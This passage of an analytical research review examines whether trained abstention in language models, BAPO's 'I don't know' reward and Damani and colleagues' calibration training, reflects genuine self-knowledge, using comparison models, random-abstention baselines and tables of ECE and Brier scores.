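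The other figures for this test cast doubt on that. The model got 51.1% of the fictional questions right, and its "yes" or "no" matched the outcome 49.0% of the time. Always saying "no" would have matched 48.9% of the time. With these figures, d' can be positive only if the model said "no" to nearly every question, so the estimate of 0.65 must be based on very few "yes" replies.

The main results still show that training can improve discrimination as well as caution. They don't show whether the models gained private information, because the study included no outside predictor for comparison. The models also answered simple factual questions without long reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about what extra reasoning adds.

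### Whether the refused questions were too hard

In *BAPO*, Liu and colleagues trained search agents to decline questions beyond their ability. The model made eight attempts at each training question. If none was right, the attempts that ended in "I don't know" earned half a point. They mostly switched this reward off early in training so that the model would learn to solve problems before learning to decline them.

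The researchers checked the refusals by giving the same questions to a comparison model trained only to answer correctly. It failed on 75–77% of the questions that the BAPO models had declined, depending on model size. Its error rate on all questions was 43–55%, so the BAPO models had declined harder questions than average. The real gap may be larger, because the researchers took the best of five attempts when deciding whether the comparison model had failed.

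The random-abstention test gives a similar result. At 3 billion parameters, the comparison model answered every question and got 45.1% right. The BAPO model declined 16.8% of the questions and still got 44.8% of all questions right. If the comparison model had declined the same share at random, it would have got only 37.5% right. The BAPO model must therefore have declined few questions that the comparison model got right, unless it made up for them by solving questions that the comparison model got wrong.

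Giving half a point for every "I don't know", whether or not any attempt had succeeded, reduced right answers much more. The model declined 53.1% of questions, and its share of right answers fell to 30.6%. That was still better than declining as many questions at random, which would have left about 21%.

BAPO's refusals are good evidence of self-knowledge in the weak sense but poor evidence of it in the strong sense, because the check counts a refusal as justified when a different model also fails. A model that only recognised questions that are hard for everyone would do well on this check. A search agent can also see when its searches found nothing useful, but so could anyone else reading the results.

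### Separating the reward from the reasoning

The BAPO comparison isolates the effect of training fairly well, because both models started from the same parameters and reasoned before answering. But because both models reasoned, the comparison can't show what the reasoning contributed.

Comparing two publicly released models is even less informative. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, for example, are both reasoning models, so comparing them would not show the effect of adding reasoning. They may also differ in knowledge, training and how OpenAI rewarded abstention. If one declined far more questions than the other while giving almost as many right answers, its abstentions would be better than random, but any of these differences could be the cause.

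A better experiment would vary the reward and the reasoning separately. Damani and colleagues came close by testing each of their HotpotQA models with and without a passage in which the model analysed its uncertainty before stating its confidence.

| Training reward | Analysis of uncertainty | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA Brier score | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
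| Correctness alone | No | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness alone | Yes | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Correctness and calibration | No | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and calibration | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The analysis improved both measures under both rewards, but changing the reward had a much larger effect than adding this extra reasoning. On HotpotQA, the calibration-trained model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for the correctness-trained model with it.

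The experiment doesn't show whether the analysis improved discrimination. The researchers reported AUROC for only two of the four conditions, the correctness-trained model without the analysis and the calibration-trained model with it, so the lower Brier scores could come from better calibration alone. The calibration-trained model had also learned to write the analysis during training, so leaving it out may have hurt partly because the format was unfamiliar. The extra reasoning was short, at roughly 80 to 140 tokens, while a reasoning model may write thousands. To settle the question, researchers could train one copy of a model to reason at length and another to answer directly, give both the same reward for accurate confidence, and compare how well they judge a fixed set of answers.
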